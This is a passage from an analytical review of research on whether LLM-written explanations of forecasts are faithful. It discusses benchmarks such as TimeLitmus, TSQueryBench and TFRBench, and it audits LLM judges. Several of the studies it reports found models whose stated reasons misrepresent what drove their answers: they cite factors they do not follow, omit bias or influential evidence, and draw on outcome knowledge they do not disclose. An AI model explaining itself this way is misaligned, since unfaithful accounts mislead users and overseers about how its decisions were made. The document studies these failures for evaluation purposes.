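Researchers have based definitions of faithfulness on both kinds of change. *FaithLM* (Chuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines an explanation as faithful if contradicting its content shifts the prediction. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) compares the concepts in the input that an explanation implies were influential with those that actually were. This second definition also catches omissions. In a test of social bias, the researchers found explanations that hid the bias's influence on the answer.

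If the prediction stays the same when the stated reason changes, the model may still have used that reason. When a holiday and a storm would each be enough to keep predicted use low, removing either one changes little, even though the LLM takes both into account. A model that answers in categories, such as "moderate" or "severe", may also respond to a change, but not enough to switch categories.

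### Paired questions about shares and traffic

TimeLitmus, which Gong and Jiang released in September 2026, tests ten LLMs by changing their inputs. It contains 4,856 test records, 3,000 about finance and 1,856 about road traffic. For each record, the LLM receives a time series and a short text about an event, and must give a prediction and the evidence behind it.

In finance, the series contains a share's recent prices, returns and trading volume, and the event might be an analyst's recommendation. The LLM predicts a strong rise, weak rise, weak fall or strong fall. In traffic, the series contains speed, flow and road occupancy for the hour before an incident report, and the LLM predicts minimal, moderate or severe disruption.

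The central test uses 546 pairs of questions. The two questions in a pair differ only in the series (436 pairs) or the event (110 pairs). They always have different correct answers, according to rules that Gong and Jiang based on earlier research. For example, good earnings news should produce a strong rise after a quiet period but only a weak one after the price has already climbed, because investors had partly expected the news. The LLM answers each question separately, without being told that the question belongs to a pair.

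Two rates summarise the results. The citation rate is the share of pairs in which at least one of the two explanations mentions the factor that changed. The claim-supported dependence rate, or support rate for short, is calculated only from those pairs:

$$\text{Citation rate}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} C_i\qquad\qquad \text{Support rate}=\frac{\sum_i C_iB_i}{\sum_i C_i}$$

*N* is the number of pairs. *C<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the explanations for pair *i* mention the changed factor and 0 otherwise. *B<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if both answers are correct and 0 otherwise. If an LLM's explanations mention the factor in 90 of 100 pairs, and both answers are correct in 18 of those 90, its citation rate is 90% and its support rate is 20%.

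| What changed | Citation rate across the ten LLMs | Support rate |
|---|---|---|
| Share's price history | 11% to 55% | 4% to 30% |
| Financial event | 96% to 100% | 5% to 61% |
| Traffic readings | 27% to 100% (over 90% for eight LLMs) | 4% to 22% |
| Traffic incident | 37% to 100% (100% for eight LLMs) | 7% to 64% |

The gap is widest for traffic, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned the changed readings in every pair but answered both questions correctly in only 11%. DeepSeek R1 had the highest support rate for traffic readings, at 21.6%.

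In one finance pair, the LLM MiniMax-M3 was given data on a share that had lost about 10% in 30 days. In one version an analyst downgraded the share to "Underperform", and in the other an analyst upgraded it to 4.5 stars. The explanations correctly described the downgrade as negative and the upgrade as positive, but MiniMax-M3 predicted a strong fall both times. A reader who saw only the downgrade version would have found the prediction correct and the reason convincing.

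The models may be stating what should matter without using it to make their predictions. Gong and Jiang also showed them pairs of traffic scenes side by side and asked how the expected disruption would change. When the correct answer was an increase or a decrease, the models chose it 80% to 92% of the time. An LLM that has learned the general rule can include it in an explanation whether or not the rule affected its answer.

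Three people who had not helped build the benchmark each answered 200 questions, with the same information as the LLMs. The table compares their average score with that of the best LLM for each kind of question, so the scores in the LLM column come from several models. A pair counted as correct only if both answers were correct.

| Type of question | Field | People | Best LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single questions | Finance | 71.7% | 55.0% |
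| Single questions | Traffic | 70.0% | 45.0% |
| Pairs with a changed series | Finance | 53.3% | 20.0% |
| Pairs with a changed series | Traffic | 46.7% | 30.0% |
| Similar real cases with different answers | Finance | 36.7% | 25.0% |
| Similar real cases with different answers | Traffic | 41.7% | 15.0% |

People did better throughout, so the inputs contain enough information to answer more questions correctly than the LLMs did. The samples were small, though. The percentages are consistent with 20 items in each row, which would make each item worth five percentage points for an LLM. For people, Gong and Jiang scored only the predictions, so there is no human support rate to compare with the models'. People, too, might mention factors that don't affect their answers.

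### What the support rate measures

"Claim-supported dependence" measures how often both answers in a pair are correct. This is a stricter requirement than the name suggests, because a prediction can depend on the factor in the explanation even when an answer is wrong. For example, if the correct answers to a traffic pair are "moderate" and "severe" and an LLM answers "minimal" and "moderate", it has responded to the change in the right direction, but the pair counts as unsupported.

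The rate can also be above zero when the prediction doesn't depend on the stated reason. An LLM that always mentioned the changed factor and then picked an answer at random would be correct on both questions in 1/4 × 1/4, or about 6%, of finance pairs, and in 1/3 × 1/3, or about 11%, of traffic pairs. For changes to the traffic readings, only five of the ten LLMs exceeded 11%, two of them by less than four percentage points. For changes to price history, eight exceeded 6%, but this is a weak baseline because these changes affect only the strength of the expected move. An LLM that got the direction right from the news and guessed at random between the two strengths would get 25% of pairs right, while the best LLM got 13.7%.

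Scoring below a coin toss suggests that the LLMs often gave the same answer twice. The two correct answers always differ, so an LLM that repeats its answer can be right on at most one question. Qwen-Plus was right on 45.5% of the individual questions in these finance pairs but on both questions in only 4.3% of pairs, so it was right on exactly one question in about 82% of pairs. This doesn't prove repetition, because some of the wrong answers may have had the wrong direction. Gong and Jiang don't report how often the two answers differed, which would settle the matter.

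The pattern is different for traffic, where Gemini 3.5 Flash's published scores imply that it was right on about three-quarters of the questions on one side of the pairs and about a tenth of those on the other. This would happen if it strongly favoured one answer. It may have ignored the readings, or responded to them too weakly to choose another category.

For two smaller models, Gong and Jiang also used a more sensitive measure, the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. Hiding the whole traffic series from Qwen3.5-4B changed the logarithm of this probability by an average of only 0.002, or about 0.2% in the probability itself. Larger effects in opposite directions could have cancelled out in this average. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the model's explanations in about a quarter of the traffic pairs, which presented the readings as important evidence.

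The finance results also contain some evidence in favour of the explanations. The models mentioned the price history in only some pairs, so those can be compared with the rest. Across all ten LLMs, the published rates imply that both answers were correct in about 13% of the pairs where an explanation mentioned the changed price factor, and in about 6% of the others. The first rate was higher for every model. The models may have mentioned the factor when it was most obvious, and those pairs may also have been easier. Even so, a mention carried some information about the prediction. In traffic, most models nearly always mentioned the readings, so a mention could carry very little information.

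Even a supported pair doesn't show that the LLM used the exact factor given in its explanation. For the finance pairs, Gong and Jiang replaced the whole price history with one that met different conditions. A new history with a recent rise may also differ in volatility or trading volume, and those differences could have changed the LLM's prediction.

### Swapped and reversed reasoning

Zhou and colleagues edited the reasoning of Time-R1, the forecaster that learned partly from rationalised examples, but left the series in the prompt unchanged. While the trained model was producing its forecasts, they either replaced its reasoning about one series with its reasoning about another from the same dataset, or reversed the main conclusions, for example by turning a rising trend into a falling one and weakening or removing the seasonal pattern.

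They also trained a separate version that output only the forecast and received no reward for reasoning. The table gives the mean squared error of each version, with the increase over the original in brackets.

| Dataset | Original reasoning | No reasoning | Reasoning from another series | Reversed reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 (electricity transformer, hourly) | 5.88 | 6.06 (+3%) | 6.51 (+11%) | 6.70 (+14%) |
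| ETTm2 (electricity transformer, every 15 minutes) | 5.67 | 5.91 (+4%) | 6.32 (+11%) | 6.52 (+15%) |
| Wind | 1,354 | 1,447 (+7%) | 1,590 (+17%) | 1,655 (+22%) |

The last two columns are good evidence that the text influences the forecast, since nothing else changed. Wrong reasoning also led to worse forecasts than no reasoning, as expected if the model uses the text's content. Some of this decline might occur because the text was unusual rather than because of its meaning, since reasoning that contradicted the input was rare in Time-R1's training. Rewording the original reasoning without changing its meaning would show how large that effect is.

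The experiment can't show that the reasoning is complete. Suppose Time-R1's explanation is that use is rising and peaks every evening, but its forecast also depends on a dip two days ago. Reversing the written trend would change the forecast even though the explanation omits the dip. The edits also changed several statements at once, so they don't show which statement affected the forecast.

The small size of the effect suggests that the stated reasoning leaves out much of what determines the forecast. An LLM that relied on the text alone should do very badly when told that a rising series is falling, but the error increased by only 14% to 22%. By comparison, removing the timestamps from the prompt template raised the error on ETTh1 by 69%. Time-R1 apparently still based much of its forecast directly on the series. The version with no reasoning is further evidence of this, since its error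 was only 3% to 7% higher, but it was trained differently, so it isn't the same model with its reasoning removed.

These figures also measure error, which is an indirect sign of influence. If the true value is 60 and an edit moves the forecast from 58 to 62, the forecast changes by 4 but the error is still 2. Zhang and colleagues tested influence more directly by changing the stated height of a peak in TimeOmni-o1's instructions and checking whether the forecast peak moved.

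Averages can hide large differences between cases. *ReasonCast* (2026) describes a system that adjusts demand forecasts using written descriptions of the expected trend. When the researchers inverted the descriptions and kept the series fixed, the error rose in 13 of 15 test periods, with a median increase of 0.76 percentage points. It rose by 25.33 points in the period around the Spring Festival and Valentine's Day, which depended heavily on special events. A test that covered only ordinary weeks would have shown little effect.

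### Do question-answering systems read the series?

Some systems answer questions about a series, such as whether it contains an anomaly or which of two series varies more. A user might assume that such answers come from the numbers, but an LLM can sometimes guess from the wording of the question and the options. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Do Time-Series QA Systems Read the Time Series?*, a study from October 2026, tested four of these systems on 2,600 items. They kept each question the same and changed the series in six ways:

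- shuffling the values
- replacing every value with the average
- replacing the values with random noise
- using a series from another item
- replacing every value with zero
- removing the series altogether.

Removing the series had a surprising effect on questions about patterns such as trends and cycles:

| System | Accuracy with the series | Accuracy without it | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
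| TimeOmni-1 | 60.5% | 52.8% | 48.2% |
| ChatTS | 59.9% | 59.2% | 30.5% |
| Time-MQA | 55.1% | 44.0% | 34.7% |
| TimeOmni-VL | 58.4% | 58.9% | 48.0% |

ChatTS and TimeOmni-VL were about as accurate without the time series as with it. This suggests that ChatTS wasn't using the series, but the series clearly influenced TimeOmni-VL, because nearly half of its answers changed without it. About 20% went from right to wrong and about 20% from wrong to right, so its accuracy stayed about the same.

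When the series was removed in anomaly detection, ChatTS answered "anomalous" to every question and the other three systems always answered "normal". Their accuracy of 46% or 54% was therefore just the share of items for which that answer was correct.

The forecasting results were also misleading. Replacing a series with its average made three systems' forecasts more accurate, and cut TimeOmni-1's error from 1.74 to 1.32. Chen and colleagues found that the forecasts had moved towards the historical average, which is often a safe guess. The improvement is therefore better evidence that the systems used the original pattern badly than that they forecast flat series well.

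Chen and colleagues also avoided one of the problems with TimeLitmus's support rate by separating two kinds of wrong answer. When they changed a series, the correct answer sometimes changed too. For example, if both series become flat, neither varies more than the other. For 327 such cases, they calculated the new correct answer, then counted how often each system gave it and how often each gave the old answer. TimeOmni-1, ChatTS and TimeOmni-VL gave the new answer in 78% to 83% of cases and Time-MQA in 51%. The systems gave the old answer in 6% to 18%.

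These results are much better than those in TimeLitmus, but the cases were also easier. In 233 of the 327 cases, every value in a series had become the same number. When the new data came from another real item, the systems gave the new correct answer in only 45% to 67% of cases. Deciding which series varies more also requires only a comparison of two ranges, whereas TimeLitmus requires a judgement about how a market or a road will react.

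A separate part of the study examined the rationales that TimeOmni-1 and TimeOmni-VL wrote for the original series. An LLM judge found that the final answer agreed with the rationale's conclusion in 64% of TimeOmni-1's outputs and 92% of TimeOmni-VL's, but the reasoning was valid in only 27% and 34%, respectively. In one case, TimeOmni-1 correctly calculated that one series had a range of 14 and the other 7.29, then wrote that the latter range was larger and gave that as its answer. In another, its rationale ended with the correct option, A, but its final answer was B.

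In the first case, the answer may have followed from a bad step in the reasoning. The second case shows that an answer doesn't have to depend on the reasoning at all. However, Chen and colleagues didn't repeat the audit after changing the series, so they can't say whether the features in a rationale were the ones that affected the answer. Even if a system's answer changed with every change in the series, its stated reason could still be wrong each time.

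### Influences missing from the rationale

A rationale can also leave out something that did change the prediction. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, studied an LLM that predicts world events from news articles. They removed articles from the prompt and compared the new forecast and reasoning with the originals. In 23% of the cases where an article had a large influence, removing it changed the forecast without a corresponding change in the reasoning. When the researchers inserted invented evidence, the reasoning omitted its influence in only 2.9% of cases.

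Knowledge from training is harder to test because it isn't in the prompt, where researchers could delete it. Researchers often test LLM forecasters on past events and instruct them to use only what people knew before a certain date. Li, Wang and colleagues tested this instruction in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (January 2026), using nine LLMs and 477 yes-or-no questions from forecasting tournaments. Some of the events took place before the models' training data ended, and others afterwards.

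The instruction removed only 48% of the models' advantage on the earlier questions. When asked to reason first, the models trained for reasoning didn't mention later events in 98.8% of their rationales, but they had a larger remaining advantage than the other models. Human forecasters did about equally well on both sets, so the earlier questions weren't noticeably easier. A forecast can therefore benefit from knowledge of the outcome even when the rationale doesn't mention later events.

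Neither study used numerical series, but leakage is a plausible risk when someone tests an LLM on old share prices or a public dataset. The LLM might have memorized that a price fell in a certain month but attribute its forecast to a weakening trend. It can help to replace the weakening trend in the input with a strong one. If the LLM still forecasts the same fall, the trend wasn't the reason.

### Do the results conflict?

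TimeLitmus suggests that models mention factors their predictions don't follow, while the Time-R1 experiment shows that changing the reasoning changes the forecast. Both can be true, because Gong and Jiang changed the facts and looked at the answer, whereas Zhou and colleagues changed the written reasoning. An LLM's answer can depend on its written reasoning even when that reasoning misrepresents the facts behind the answer. This is the third row of the table in the holiday example.

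The experiments also used different models and measures. Time-R1 was trained with rewards for accurate forecasts after written reasoning, whereas the LLMs in TimeLitmus answered questions without training for the task. Forecast error reflects small shifts in a model's output that may not change its answer to a multiple-choice question.

Sarfati and colleagues' results seem to conflict more directly with those for Time-R1. They found that their model's forecast was largely determined before it began to reason, and that reasoning improved accuracy only slightly. Even if the same is true of Time-R1, edits to its reasoning could still change its forecast, because they can introduce text that the model would not have written itself. Leaving out Time-R1's reasoning made its forecasts only slightly worse, which is consistent with this explanation.

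*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reports that explanations help readers predict a model's answers in similar cases. This is also compatible with these results, because an explanation can help in this way and still mention factors that had no effect. The finance results suggest something similar, since a mention made a correct pair about twice as likely.

### The same tests for post-hoc text

Editing the text of a post-hoc explanation cannot affect the prediction, which has already been made. Changing the input works well and is often easier than with an LLM, because most forecasters run quickly and many give the same output every time for the same input. With those models, any difference in the prediction comes from the change to the input.

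Take the explanation "the forecast is high because use has risen for three weeks", which was false of the simple city model from the first section. To test it, someone can remove the rise without changing the latest value, and then do the opposite:

| Use in the past four weeks (GWh) | What changed | Forecast (GWh) |
|---|---|---|
| 51, 54, 57, 60 | Nothing | 58 |
| 60, 60, 60, 60 | No rise, same latest value | 58 |
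| 41, 44, 47, 50 | Same rise, lower latest value | 52 |

The forecast follows the latest value regardless of the rise. Lowering the whole series would have been a poor test on its own, because someone defending the original sentence could argue that use was no longer high. The same approach works for the alternating series, where changing the last value is enough to distinguish the two rules.

Real explanations often refer to broader properties, such as volatility. *PAX-TS* (2025) can test these for any forecaster. It changes one property of the input at a time, such as its trend, mean or variance, reruns the forecaster, and measures how much a chosen property of the forecast changes. In one example, changing the input's mean, variance or trend affected the highest forecast value more than changing the input's highest value did. A natural-sounding explanation that attributed the forecast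 peak to an earlier peak would have named one of the weaker influences.

To use this on text, a tester would first turn each sentence into a testable claim, such as "a weaker trend would lower the forecast". A vague sentence such as "the forecast reflects recent market conditions" would fail at this step, because no change to the input could contradict it. The tester would then make a realistic edit to the property named in the claim and compare its effect with the effects of equally large edits to properties the explanation doesn't mention. This applies Matton and colleagues' comparison to a forecaster. If the unmentioned properties have larger effects, the explanation has left out the main reasons, even if everything in it is true.

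## Are the statements in an explanation true, and can a language model check them?

An explanation can correctly name the input that drove a forecast and still misstate the figures. It may give last week's use as 90 GWh when it was 60, or describe an attribution of −15 as raising the forecast. Checking for these errors means comparing the text with the series and the attribution table, which doesn't require running the model again. Researchers have used both programs and other LLMs to do this.

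### Why overlap with a reference text cannot verify a number

Researchers often evaluate translations and summaries by comparing them with a reference text. BLEU and ROUGE, two older measures, count shared words and phrases. BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words, so it also gives credit for synonyms. *TSQueryBench* rejects all three for explanations of time series because none of them uses the data.

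For the city that used 51, 54, 57 and 60 GWh, the reference sentence is "Use rose from 51 to 60 GWh over four weeks."

| Generated sentence | Reference words it contains | True? |
|---|---|---|
| "Use rose from 51 to 90 GWh over four weeks." | 9 of 10 | No |
| "Consumption went up by 9 GWh between the first week and the last." | 1 of 10 | Yes |

BERTScore would score "consumption" and "use" as similar, but it would probably score 60 and 90 as similar too. Adding more references wouldn't solve the problem, because people can describe the same series correctly in many ways, and one wrong digit can make any of those descriptions false.

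### Checks by program

A program can check a claim about the data by recomputing it. If the text mentions a rise of 9 GWh, the program subtracts the first value from the last. For a claim about the model, it can compare the stated sign and size with the attribution table and check whether the contributions add up to the forecast.

Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, checked the factor names and signs in the output of a system that explains credit decisions. The data are loan applications rather than time series, but the text is generated from an attribution table in the same way. Phi-2, a small LLM with 2.7 billion parameters, received the four most important factors for an applicant, each with its sign. In the case they audited, it described three of the four as raising the risk when they lowered it.

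The prompt was already restrictive. It also told Phi-2 to avoid numerals, so the text gave no sizes that a program could compare. Pratama and Tseng conclude that developers need to verify the LLM's text even when the prompt is careful. One case with a small model doesn't show how often stronger LLMs make this mistake, but checking signs takes so little effort that there is hardly a reason to skip it.

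Adding up the contributions can reveal a gap that checking them one by one would miss. In a sample explanation from *From XAI to Stories*, the model forecasts 175.44 kWh from a baseline of 152.00. The prompt, as printed, lists SHAP values for five of the nine inputs:

$$152.00+12.34-5.21+3.45-8.12+2.89=157.35$$

SHAP values have to add up to the forecast, so the four missing inputs, all earlier weeks' use, must have contributed the other 18.09 kWh. The LLM wrote that last week's use was "the strongest factor" and raised the forecast by about 12 kWh, that the season lowered it by about 8, and that a holiday added about 3. Each figure matches the prompt, but together they account for only 7 of the 23 kWh between the baseline and the forecast. One of the missing inputs may have mattered more than last week's use.

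### A layered audit

*Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model* (Pan, Meng and Suk, 2026) combines several such checks. It too uses another kind of data, the records of American high-school students. A black-box model estimates how much taking advanced mathematics would change a student's probability of enrolling in a four-year college. A program breaks each estimate down into a ledger, and a large LLM turns the ledger into a paragraph. A small LLM then learns from thousands of these examples to produce the estimate, the ledger and the paragraph by itself.

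This is the ledger for one student:

| Term | Contribution to the probability |
|---|---|
| Average effect for all students | +0.2289 |
| Private school | −0.0463 |
| High mathematics score | −0.0409 |
| Below-average socioeconomic status | +0.0382 |
| Expects to complete a bachelor's degree | +0.0306 |
| Mathematics score combined with school climate | −0.0156 |
| Residual (what the other terms leave unexplained) | +0.0201 |
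| **Estimated effect** | **+0.2150** |

The audit has four layers:

1. The ledger must add up. Every factor it cites must appear in the paragraph with the student's value and the signed contribution, and every number in the paragraph must come from the ledger.
2. The cited factors must be ones that influenced the estimate.
3. The recommendation to the student must match the one that follows from the original model or, in simulations, from the true effect.
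4. The system should not recommend the courses to students they would harm.

A program can't easily detect an invented cause, so Pan and colleagues try to prevent the large LLM from writing one. They let the LLM interpret a contribution only with phrases from a short list, such as "lower socioeconomic status is associated with larger benefits". A program derives this list from the fitted model.

The small LLM wrote paragraphs about 1,834 students it had not seen in training. On the first layer, 98.8% of these paragraphs passed every check, and 99.7% of the ledgers added up. Most of the failures were minor, such as using the wrong direction word for a small contribution.

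However, this layer compares the paragraph with a ledger that the small LLM wrote itself. The LLM's estimates correlated at only 0.71 with the original model's, and it recommended advanced mathematics to all 1,834 students, including 34 whom the original model advised against taking it. In simulations, where the researchers knew the true effects, about 99.8% of paragraphs passed this check whether the small LLM had learned from the true effects or from a realistic, error-prone estimator. When it had learned from the estimator, about 26% of the factors it cited had no real influence on the effect.

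The sum is also easy to satisfy, because the residual absorbs whatever the other terms leave over. In the example, the residual is larger than one of the cited contributions, but the published paragraph doesn't mention it. A reader who adds up the figures in the text gets 0.1949 instead of 0.2150.

Free prose is harder to check than a ledger, because a program first has to split it into separate claims and someone has to decide what a word such as "slightly" means in numbers. In the example from *Quality Without Usefulness* described earlier, GPT-4o wrote that the season raised a household's forecast "slightly", although the season had the largest of the nine attributions. A program that checked only figures and signs would have missed this. A program also cannot use the series or the table to test a claim about the world, such as that mild autumn weather reduces the need for heating. An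 LLM judge can give a verdict on any of these sentences, but the verdict may be wrong.

### Can an LLM recognise a correct explanation?

*TSQueryBench* tests LLM judges on 500 synthetic series of 100 to 500 steps. It has 50 series for each of ten question types, such as whether the series contains a spike or which half has the steeper trend. A program generated the series, so the right answers are known exactly.

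The program also writes three explanations of each series. In one example, the value jumps from 16.17 to 89.20 at step 35:

- The correct explanation puts the spike at step 35 and the increase at 451.51%.
- The partly correct one gives the right step but an increase of 470.4%. The program makes such texts by changing each figure at random by up to 15% in either direction.
- The incorrect one denies that there is an anomaly and puts the largest deviation around step 40. Texts of this kind are wordy and hedged, to make them sound plausible.

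Six LLMs wrote their own explanations, which a person graded. The LLMs also picked the best of the three ready-made explanations and labelled individual explanations as correct, partly correct or incorrect.

| Model | Wrote a correct explanation | Picked the best of three | Labelled one alone correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 38% | 84% | 72% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 36% | 67% | 67% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 30% | 74% | 56% |
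| Gemma 3 12B | 13% | 56% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18% | 49% | 29% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 31% | 41% | 35% |
| Random guessing | close to 0% | 33% | 33% |

The paper concludes that LLMs are much more reliable as judges than as writers. Part of the gap comes from guessing, which earns a third of the marks in the judging tasks and almost none in writing. One way to correct for this is to calculate how much of the possible improvement over guessing each model achieved:

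$$\frac{\text{accuracy}-1/3}{1-1/3}$$

By this measure, Qwen3 8B's score falls from 84% to 76%, still twice its score for writing. Claude 3 Haiku's falls from 41% to about 12%, well below its 31% for writing. When labelling single explanations, Claude 3 Haiku was barely above chance and Llama 3.1 8B was below it. In four of the ten question types, Claude 3 Haiku was right exactly a third of the time, the same result it would have got by giving every text the same label.

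Picking the best of three texts may also be easier than it looks. A judge could reject the wordy, hedged text on style alone, guess between the other two, and be right half the time without looking at the series. Two of the six models were right no more often than that.

The advantage of judging also doesn't hold for every type of question, although the paper describes it as consistent. For simple spikes, four of the six models wrote correct explanations more often than they picked correct ones. Gemma 4 31B wrote a correct explanation for 98% of these series but picked the correct one for only 50%.

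The strongest evidence for the paper's conclusion comes from changes in volatility, where the models wrote correct explanations for 0% to 4% of series but picked the correct explanation for 36% to 62%. However, the written answers were graded strictly. In one example, Qwen3 8B correctly said that the swings became smaller, but it put the change at step 34 instead of step 45 and gave no standard deviations. The question had asked only roughly when the change occurred and how the variability compared before and after, but the grader marked the answer incorrect, the same label as for an answer that there was no change.

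These results are a poor guide to the best judges now available. Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B date from 2024, and most of the other models are small. Stronger models would probably both judge better and write better explanations, so the gap could narrow. Qwen3 8B was the best judge despite being one of the smallest models, so size alone doesn't determine how well a model judges.

The models judged explanations more reliably than they wrote them, but their judgements still need another check. Even Qwen3 8B mislabelled 28% of single explanations. In a separate task, where the models had to find every anomaly in a series, Gemma 4 31B reported the right number in 45% of cases, and no other model exceeded 25%. Models that miscount this often can't be trusted to verify a sentence that mentions nine anomalies, but a program can count them once someone has defined what an anomaly is.

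### How two LLM judges scored 660 explanations

*From XAI to Stories* used LLM judges to find out which part of an explanation system matters most. The researchers varied four things in a factorial design, which combines the options for each factor with those for the others:

- the forecaster: XGBoost and random forest, which both use decision trees, a neural network, or the classical statistical model SARIMAX
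- the attributions in the prompt: SHAP, LIME or none
- the LLM that wrote the explanation: GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B or DeepSeek-R1
- the prompt: eight versions, from a plain instruction to a procedure that merges seven drafts.

SARIMAX appeared only without attributions, and DeepSeek-R1 did not receive the two prompts for step-by-step reasoning because it already reasons that way. These exclusions left 660 explanations.

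The judges used a method called G-Eval. A judge LLM receives a rubric, works through a list of steps and gives a score from 1 to 5. G-Eval doesn't simply take the number that the judge writes. It uses the probability the judge assigns to each possible score:

$$\text{Score}=\sum_{i=1}^{5} i\cdot P(\text{score}=i)$$

If a judge gives a probability of 10% to a score of 3, 60% to a 4 and 30% to a 5, the weighted score is 0.3 + 2.4 + 1.5 = 4.2. Weighted scores can separate two texts that would both have received a 4. In earlier research, G-Eval's scores correlated only moderately with human ratings (0.514).

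GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 scored each text for accuracy, relevance to a lay user, relevance to an expert, and helpfulness in judging how close the forecast was likely to be. The researchers averaged the two judges' scores and calculated omega-squared, an estimate of how much of the variation in scores goes with a particular choice:

$$\omega^2=\frac{(k-1)(F-1)}{(k-1)(F-1)+N}$$

*k* is the number of options, *N* is the number of explanations, and *F* is the ratio of the variation between options to the variation among explanations that share an option. If the choice makes no difference, *F* is about 1 and omega-squared is about 0. For the effect of the choice among the three LLMs on relevance to experts, *F* was 332.15, so omega-squared was 662.3 / (662.3 + 660), or 0.50.

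| Choice | Accuracy | Lay relevance | Expert relevance | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Prompt | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Forecaster (without SARIMAX) | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Attributions | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

Attributions clearly improved only relevance to experts, where the score rose from 3.78 to 3.94 with LIME and 3.97 with SHAP. GPT-4o gained most from SHAP (from 3.79 to 4.13), while Llama 3 showed no clear gain. The choice of LLM mattered far more than attributions, with DeepSeek-R1's texts averaging 4.66, GPT-4o's 4.29 and Llama 3's 3.90.

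The paper's finding that asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered quality is less secure. Explanations from that prompt averaged 4.17, compared with 4.35 for the plain prompt, but only the plain prompt's average includes explanations by DeepSeek-R1, the highest-scoring model. When the judges ranked matched sets of explanations from all eight prompts, the step-by-step prompt came slightly ahead of the plain one. Merging seven drafts came first in both comparisons, but it used about seven times as many tokens as the plain prompt for a gain of 0.09 points.

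### What the scores can support

The 660 explanations describe only 12 forecasts, one from each of four models for each of three weeks, all for a single household near Paris. Each forecast has 66 explanations, or 22 if the model is SARIMAX. Judging them gives good information about the LLMs and prompts but much less about the forecasting models, because anything unusual about a week affects every explanation of that week's forecasts.

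No people rated the texts, so the results depend on the judges' preferences. The paper lists known biases of LLM judges: they may favour texts from their own model family, longer texts, and texts that come first or last in a list. The researchers reduced the effect of length by limiting explanations to 200 words, but they couldn't entirely avoid the bias towards a judge's own model family because DeepSeek-R1 both wrote and judged explanations.

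Self-preference is unlikely to explain DeepSeek-R1's whole lead over GPT-4o, which was 0.37 points on the average of two judges. If GPT-4 had scored both models equally, DeepSeek-R1 would have had to overrate its own texts by about 0.74 points to produce that lead. GPT-4 may also have favoured GPT-4o, a related model. Publishing each judge's scores separately would show how large these effects were. The judges broadly agreed when ranking prompts, but this could be because they share a preference for a certain style.

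One of the eight prompts makes the evaluation circular in another way. GPT-4o grades each draft for accuracy, clarity and other qualities, and the writer revises it, up to a limit of six attempts. The final text has therefore already passed one LLM's grading before two others score it. The revisions did not raise the average score, which was 4.35 with both this prompt and the plain one.

The accuracy score needs the most careful interpretation. The judges compared the text only with the information in the prompt, so a text can score 5 if it correctly repeats a misleading attribution or a bad forecast. For one week in November 2009, the neural network forecast 262.3 kWh and the random forest 164.1 kWh, but the household used 208.2 kWh. A text that accurately reported either forecast could have scored 5. Average accuracy scores were almost the same for all the forecasters, although their errors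 differed greatly.

The rubric also doesn't require the judges to add up the contributions, so the sample explanation that accounted for 7 of 23 kWh could have received full marks for accuracy, even though a few lines of code would have found the gap.

### Why an interpretable model scored badly

SARIMAX produced the most surprising result. It forecasts from recent values, past errors and the same season in earlier years, and an analyst can inspect the coefficient for each. One might expect such a model to be the easiest to explain. Among explanations written without attributions, however, those for SARIMAX had the lowest average:

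| Criterion | XGBoost | Random forest | Neural network | SARIMAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lay relevance | 4.61 | 4.26 | 4.07 | 4.04 |
| Helpfulness | 4.54 | 4.29 | 4.32 | 4.12 |
| Expert relevance | 3.89 | 3.68 | 3.76 | 3.76 |
| Accuracy | 4.51 | 4.46 | 4.50 | 4.47 |
| Average | 4.39 | 4.17 | 4.16 | 4.10 |

The researchers call this an "interpretability paradox" because SARIMAX also forecast better than the random forest and the neural network on their main measure. They suggest that LLMs may have seen more text about feature importance than about the coefficients of statistical models, but they say this needs testing.

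A simpler explanation is that the prompts differed. For SARIMAX, the LLM received the full statistical summary, with coefficients, standard errors and diagnostics. For the other three models, it received only the forecast, the inputs and some error figures. The LLM therefore had to explain much more technical material to a lay reader for SARIMAX, and the SARIMAX explanations scored lower on the two criteria that the judges applied from a lay user's point of view. Their scores for accuracy and relevance to experts were about the same as those for the random forest and the neural network.

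An explanation with a low score here may also contain as much information about the model as one with a higher score. An explanation of SARIMAX could describe how the model works, while an explanation of the neural network written without attributions could only be a guess. The judges' criteria didn't account for this difference. A fairer test would give the LLM a short table of contributions for all four models, which is possible for SARIMAX because its forecast is a sum of terms.

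### When the reference explanation is wrong

*TFRBench* (Ahamed, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) uses an LLM judge to score the reasoning that LLMs write before they forecast. It covers ten datasets, including solar power, traffic, retail sales and share prices. The judge, Gemini 3 Pro, rates each text from 1 to 5 on its use of domain knowledge, its account of trend and seasonality, the relevance of the events it cites, and how well the forecast follows from it.

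The judge compares each text with a reference that other LLMs wrote. To create the references, one LLM searches for events such as holidays and storms, another writes the reasoning, and a third turns the reasoning into a forecast. A reference enters the benchmark only if its forecast beats a baseline that repeats the last seasonal cycle and an LLM verifier gives the reference at least 4 out of 5. These conditions eliminated 83.9% of the 103,660 candidates.

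Ahamed and colleagues report that models with better reasoning scores also forecast more accurately. But the judge is given the actual future values, and one of its four scales measures whether the text got the trend and seasonality right, so a model that forecasts badly will tend to get lower reasoning scores too. The verifier has the same problem, because its instructions allow high scores only for forecasts with small errors.

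A check with human raters avoided this circularity. Three experts rated 20 texts without seeing the errors or the verifier's scores, and their ratings correlated with the verifier's at 0.70. They rated accepted texts higher than rejected ones on all four scales, with the smallest difference in how well the forecast followed from the reasoning (4.07 against 3.78). These results are encouraging, but 20 texts are a very small sample of a benchmark with thousands.

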